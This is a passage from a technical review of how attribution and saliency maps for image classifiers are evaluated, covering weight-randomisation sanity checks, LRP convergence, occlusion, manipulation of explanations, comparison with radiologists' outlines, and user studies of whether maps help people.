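Another approach is to train the network on data in which only one feature determines the label. Examples are the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow and the network trained on DNA with inserted motifs.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. For the same picture, a faithful map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did this, and they looked clearly different from the maps for a network with random weights.

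This shows that guided backpropagation can reveal which of two objects a network was trained on, but not that it can tell two classes apart within one network, where it had produced nearly identical maps for a dog and a cat. Networks trained on different tasks can differ in every layer, while two classes in the same network share everything except the last set of weights.

### Artificial tests and ordinary classifiers

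Cartoon birds, grey scenes and disconnected grids are much simpler than the pictures and networks people want explained, so the results may not carry over. Hesse and colleagues compare their dataset to a laboratory experiment, which is also less realistic but more controlled. They argue that it remains useful as long as attribution methods do poorly on it, but also recommend testing on natural photographs. When they tried realistic backgrounds and textured parts, the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers do use backgrounds, so this is only partly reassuring.

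Arras and colleagues reply that their test, unlike deletion tests and retraining, leaves both the trained network and its images unaltered. Rao and colleagues restored some of the connections between neighbouring photographs to make their grids more natural, and found similar results.

These replies work well when a test shows that a method fails. If a method credits a photograph that cannot affect the logit, that error is no less serious for real photographs. Rankings of methods are harder to transfer. Grad-CAM came last in the table for the synthetic scenes but had the best importance score for birds on VGG16. The tests also don't compare occlusion with DeepLIFT. Rao and colleagues included occlusion but not DeepLIFT, and the tests with synthetic scenes and birds included neither.

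### Scrambling the weights

Maps can be tested without a known correct answer by destroying what the network has learned and checking whether the map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two versions of this test. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the map with the original after each step, of which Inception v3 required 17. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

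The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. The guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random. Maps from these two guided methods can't help anyone find a fault in the network, because they would look the same without the fault.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several steps, although the correlation between the signed values had dropped to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply the slopes by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the slopes are random. Someone judging these maps by eye could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point with an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using any network.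 Its output looks much like some attribution maps.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf later confirmed that a bug in the original code for guided backpropagation had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the maps still didn't change when only the last layer was random.

The original study did not include DeepLIFT. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP maps do change when the weights are random.

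### Why some maps ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested a wider range of backward methods on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The maps from guided backpropagation, deconvolution, RectGrad and the most common forms of αβ-LRP barely depended on the later layers. DeepLIFT was the only method with modified backward rules that passed.

Their explanation for LRP is based on what happens when a method passes back only positive relevance. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one-third to that unit's neighbour. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1).

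| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

After five layers, the two classes have almost the same map. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices generally approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same pattern. The last layers can then change the map's brightness but not its shape, even though they determine the network's prediction.

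Negative values can prevent this convergence. If each layer turns (a, b) into (a − b, a + b), the starting signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 1) and (−1, 1) after one layer, and they stay at right angles after any number of layers. DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative contributions, but a negative weight moves a contribution from one total to the other. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange to test whether it prevents convergence in DeepLIFT, and the resulting maps converged like those of LRP.

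They also measured convergence directly by starting with two random signals near the output and comparing their directions as they moved back toward the input. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, reached at least 0.99 for most methods, but not for DeepLIFT or the form of LRP that matches gradient × input. Guided backpropagation also loses information about the later layers, but it does so by cutting off negative signals at each ReLU.

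The team then used structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to compare maps for the correct class and a random class in the same unaltered network. The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. This result is stronger evidence than the randomisation test because damage to the network can't explain it.

Arras and colleagues nevertheless got their best results with a form of LRP that should converge. They suggest that convergence may matter mainly in networks with many more layers than their 12, but this is doubtful because Sixt and colleagues found almost complete convergence with the same rule in a six-layer network. The questions are a more likely explanation. A new question changes the activity in the later layers, and LRP divides relevance according to that activity, so the map can move to another object. In an ordinary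 classifier, the activity is the same whichever class one asks about. Good results on questions therefore don't show that this form of LRP can explain why a classifier chose "wolf" over "husky".

### What random weights leave unchanged

The randomisation test has faults, especially when researchers use it to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a deletion test that replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three CNNs. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on the deletion test, but did worse than those three methods on the randomisation test.

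One reason is that noise scores well. Part of the SSIM formula for two maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of about zero, so this part is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score for changing its map. The plain gradient's maps are noisy, which may explain some of its success.

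The other reason is that random weights don't erase everything. While the later layers are random, the early layers still work, and if they don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can use it. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues consider two equally large groups of units that feed into another unit through random weights. By their formula, if one group is at least ten times as active, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive total from the stronger one.

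Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits stayed similar to the originals. The map should then stay similar too, and a method whose map changed completely would be less faithful.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the network's weights. They recommend using the test only to check this, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but it doesn't justify methods whose maps stay the same for different classes. The shared early layers explain why two maps should have some blank areas in common, but not why they should be nearly identical when the logits differ.

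Researchers still apply the test to new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds that the maps of a vision transformer called HiT change greatly when its weights are randomized, and suggests on this basis that the model uses the highlighted regions. The result supports a weaker conclusion, because maps of pure noise would have changed just as much.

### Why occlusion depends on every layer

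An occlusion map depends on the later layers because each of its values is the difference between the outputs of two complete runs of the network. If new weights in the last layer change these outputs, the map generally changes too. If the new weights leave all the outputs unchanged, the map correctly stays the same. The same argument covers LIME and KernelSHAP, which also use only the network's outputs. For this reason, Sixt and colleagues list occlusion among the methods that cannot suffer from convergence.

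This guarantees that an occlusion map depends on the network, but not that it identifies the right evidence. A network with random weights also has an occlusion map, which correctly shows how its meaningless outputs change when a grey square covers part of the image. Even in a trained network, the square's fill can distort the map's values.

Someone who controls the network can manipulate its explanations. *When Explanations Lie* notes that Slack and colleagues built a biased classifier that hides its bias from LIME and SHAP. Because altered inputs look different from real ones, a classifier can use a biased rule for real inputs and a harmless one for altered inputs. The same trick would work against an occlusion map with a grey fill. Viering and colleagues could also make Grad-CAM, a backward method, produce almost any map they wanted by slightly changing the network's architecture.

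### Changing the map but not the output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) left the network alone and changed the image, in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*. They chose an unrelated target map and searched for a tiny change to the pixels that would minimise

‖map of the altered image − target map‖² + γ · ‖output for the altered image − original output‖²

The first term makes the map resemble the target, the second keeps the network's output nearly constant, and γ sets the balance between them. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to people, and the network gave almost the same output, but the maps resembled the targets. In one example, the map for a photograph of a dog contained a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated. The attack worked on the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation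 and LRP.

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to how sharply the network's output curves. In the earlier ripple example, f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x), moving x from 0 to 0.00314 changes the slope from 11 to −9 but raises the output by only about 0.003. Both slopes are correct. The gradient at an attacked image is also correct, but it may be a poor guide to how the network behaves on images that look identical. Replacing each ReLU with a smoother function when computing the map reduces the curvature, and they found that this made the maps much harder to manipulate.

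They did not attack occlusion or DeepLIFT. In the example, lowering x by one unit reduces the output by about 1 from either starting point, so a measurement over a larger distance barely changes. Occlusion is therefore less sensitive to this kind of ripple, but not immune. An attacker could look for an invisible change that preserves the output for the full photograph but shifts the outputs for the copies with a hidden patch. The change would have to shift the output at every patch position where the map is supposed to change.

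## Agreement with people and usefulness to them

Researchers also judge attribution maps by comparing them with human-drawn boxes or outlines, asking viewers to rate them, and giving people tasks in which a map might help. None of these methods measures faithfulness directly. Agreement with an outline is mainly evidence that a map is plausible, and a faithful map may still be useless to the person looking at it.

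### Boxes, outlines and the pointing game

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel in each map. If that pixel lies inside the box that people drew around the object, the map counts as a hit, and a method's score is its percentage of hits. Large boxes make hits easy. If the box covers 40% of the image, a randomly chosen pixel falls inside it 40% of the time.

Intersection over union (IoU) uses the whole map. Software keeps the pixels above some threshold and compares the resulting region with the outline:

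IoU = area inside both the region and the outline / area inside at least one of them

Suppose a lesion covers 1,000 pixels. A smooth map that marks 4,000 pixels, including the entire lesion, has an IoU of 0.25. A grainy map that marks 100 scattered pixels, all on the lesion, has an IoU of 0.10. IoU therefore depends on a map's texture and on the threshold, as well as on whether the map marks the right place.

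*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) scored eight methods on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the ResNet-50 results for six of them.

| Method | Pointing game | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 91.9% | 0.134 | 0.642 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.5% | 0.101 | 0.387 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.3% | 0.169 | 0.616 |
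| Occlusion | 83.7% | 0.088 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.7% | 0.059 | 0.500 |
| LRP | 80.3% | 0.071 | 0.603 |

SmoothGrad came second in the pointing game but last at insertion. LRP came last in the pointing game but second at deletion and third at insertion. Occlusion and integrated gradients were only two points apart in the pointing game, which gives little reason to prefer either. The study did not include DeepLIFT.

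### Why a faithful map can score badly

Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung by recognizing the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would mark the drain and score zero for overlap with the radiologist's outline of the collapsed area. A method that highlighted the edge of the lung in every X-ray, whatever the network did, would score better.

A map scores high only if the network uses the evidence that the expert outlined and the map shows that evidence. If the score is low, either condition may have failed. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) raises the same objection as Jacovi and Goldberg, that the classifier may not use the features people would.

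If two methods are tested on the same network, a difference between their scores can't come from a difference in the network's accuracy. But maps that match people's expectations still have an advantage. If the network uses the drain and people expect it to use something else, the less faithful method can score higher.

### Chest X-rays

One study compared seven attribution methods, including occlusion, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM, on chest X-rays using a single network, a DenseNet121. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined findings on the same X-rays to show how well radiologists agree with each other. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the first two radiologists' outlines, but its IoU was on average 24% lower than that of the other three radiologists, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% lower. Grad-CAM did worst on findings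 that were small or had complicated shapes.

The network scored 0.969 at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell on the device in only 36% of the X-rays that showed one. The network may have recognised these patients by something other than the device, or Grad-CAM's map may have been too coarse for a thin tube, and we can't tell which by comparing the map with the device outlines.

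*SHAMSUL* (2023) also compared maps with expert annotations. Grad-CAM's highest average IoU for any condition was 0.234, for an enlarged heart. Several Grad-CAM maps covered a much larger area than the experts had marked, which can partly explain a low IoU, as in the example of the smooth map.

Some researchers record where experts look instead of asking them to draw. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. But radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule out disease, so their gaze is an imperfect record of what decided the diagnosis and even weaker evidence of what the network used.

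### Retinal scans

Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, compared ten backward methods on retinal photographs from patients with diabetic eye disease. Two retinal specialists had marked four kinds of lesion in the dataset's 81 images. The researchers used 54 for the main comparison and kept 27 to check the best result.

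Their score avoids penalising a map for its texture:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 10 by 10 cells.
2. Find the 15 cells with the most lesion pixels. Rare kinds of lesion get extra weight, so that the tiny microaneurysms that mark early disease still count.
3. Find the 15 cells with the highest total attribution.
4. Calculate the share of the specialists' cells that the map also picked.

A map that picks 11 of the 15 cells scores 0.73, while randomly chosen cells would score 0.15 on average. Average scores across the ten methods and three networks ranged from 0.21 to 0.51. The best combination, Grad-CAM on VGG16, scored 0.48 on the 27 images held out for checking.

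Scores depended on the network as well as the method. With most methods, maps of VGG16 scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher than maps of the other two networks, although InceptionV3 graded the disease slightly more accurately. VGG16 may have relied more on the marked lesions, or the methods may work better on it. The researchers also chose Grad-CAM's layer and LRP's settings based on agreement with the specialists, which favoured these two methods over those with nothing to adjust.

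This comparison included neither occlusion nor DeepLIFT. *Applicability study of AI attribution methods for ophthalmic image classification* compared DeepLIFT with two other methods, AGI and AttEXplore, on two kinds of retinal scan, and judged the maps by deletion, insertion and visual inspection. *Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs* used both occlusion and Grad-CAM on one network, with Grad-CAM mainly to show broad patterns. Specialists could not outline the correct regions in those images, because doctors don't diagnose bowel cancer from the retina. Expert outlines can't be used to check the maps of networks that find signals unknown to medicine, although those maps would be the most interesting.

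### Ratings by viewers

People may give a good rating to any map that highlights the right organ. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) includes a control for this. Three radiologists assessed 160 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, first with only the network's prediction and then with a map added, and rated each map's usefulness from 1 to 5. Of the 160 maps, 10 were random noise and 10 were drawn from the correct outlines. If the random maps got good ratings, the ratings would mean little. The fixed order is a weakness, since a radiologist may do better the second time just from looking again.

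People's ratings of attribution maps often don't match how well they perform with them. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images and noted that the maps often increased people's trust in a network without improving the decisions that people and network made together. A method can also get higher ratings than another but lead to worse performance.

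### Predicting the classifier

A stricter test is whether people who have studied a network's maps can predict its answers for new images. Colin and colleagues ran the largest such experiment in this report, with 1,150 online participants. In the learning phase, participants saw images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without maps. Leaving out the maps matters because participants could otherwise guess the label from, for example, a map that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog and a cat.

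There were three tasks, each with two possible answers:

- **Husky or wolf:** the classifier relied on the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues.
- **Leaves:** the classifier distinguished two kinds of leaf that non-experts find hard to tell apart.
- **ImageNet:** the classifier had mislabelled half of the photographs.

After the researchers excluded uncooperative participants, each group had 30 people. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions.

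| Maps shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Control map that ignores the classifier | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| Plain gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 80 | 57 |

The study used occlusion and gradient methods to explain the same classifier, and neither family did better overall. Occlusion helped people notice the background cue more than the pixel-level gradient methods did, though its lead over SmoothGrad is too small to mean much with 30 people per group. Grad-CAM helped more than occlusion. Both mark connected areas, which may make it easier to see that a map covers the snow and not the animal. On leaves, where fine detail probably matters more, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did slightly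 better. The study did not test DeepLIFT.

Colin and colleagues found that scores from faithfulness tests did not predict which maps would help people. They point out that a complete list of a network's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could use. Their result is a good reason not to choose a map for users by its deletion score alone, but it doesn't show that the deletion scores were inaccurate measures of faithfulness.

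In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found that LRP maps helped participants identify some features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images. This is partly because a map doesn't show how regions combine, as with the two bicycle wheels. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes a task designed around this problem, in which participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with different parts hidden, and predicted which would get the higher class score.

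### Noticing a spurious cue

In Müller's review, maps helped people most consistently when they were looking for faults or biases in a network. Participants who saw maps were more likely to report that a network relied on a misleading cue and less likely to recommend a biased network for sale. Professional developers said in interviews that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a network was using, though some stopped searching after finding one apparent problem in a few examples.

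*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used networks trained on pictures with captions written into them. The researchers knew roughly whether each network relied on the caption or on the picture itself. They showed 50 people maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and asked which mattered more to the network. People were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one method's maps led people to the right answer, the other's did not.

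A caption and an object appear in the same picture, so a map can mark both, and people have to judge which is marked more strongly. In the wolf task they only had to notice that the marks fell on the snow, which may explain why maps worked so much better there.

How much maps help people judge a network also depends on what is wrong with it. Müller describes experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which maps led to more realistic judgements of networks that had learned a spurious cue, but not of networks trained on mislabelled data or with partly reset weights. For the latter two, participants tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted labels. Even when the network had learned a spurious cue, they did not fully reject it.

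### When maps did not help

Müller reviewed 68 studies, 47 of which compared maps with no maps. Of those 47, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can find different effects in different conditions, and they don't show how large the effects were.

Attribution maps rarely helped people classify images. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), participants saw an image and the network's label and decided whether the label was right. Neither Grad-CAM nor extremal perturbation, which searches for the best mask of a fixed size, worked as well as showing the three most similar training images. On dog breeds, people working with the network and attribution maps did worse than the network alone. The maps' scores on the pointing game and IoU correlated poorly with how well these teams performed.

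One reply is that the task was at fault. People can recognise everyday objects without a map, so a map adds little. Estimating someone's exact age from a photograph is hard, but people probably already know where to look. And when a network confuses two similar species of fox, the maps for its right and wrong answers look almost the same, because the network relies on the fox both times. A map shows where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. This reply fits Colin and colleagues' table, where maps helped with the background cue but not with the ImageNet errors.

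Poor results can also come from the map itself. In a study of experienced chess players, one kind of map improved their choice of moves, while two others made it worse. Of the 25 studies in the review that compared ordinary maps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, 76% found the ordinary maps inferior. That figure probably overstates the advantage of the alternatives, because about half of the publications in the review used their user study to evaluate a technique they introduced.

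Neither reply removes the risk that a map makes a wrong prediction more convincing. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment in which ophthalmologists graded diabetic eye disease with the help of a network and integrated gradients. Overall, they were more accurate than when they worked alone or saw only the predictions, but they were less accurate for patients without the disease. According to Van Craenendonck and colleagues, this overdiagnosis decreased as the graders gained experience with the maps. Müller concludes more cautiously from the same experiment that the maps helped only when the network was right. A more faithful map would not necessarily have prevented the errors, because if a network misclassifies a harmless spot as a lesion, a faithful map draws the doctor's attention to that spot.
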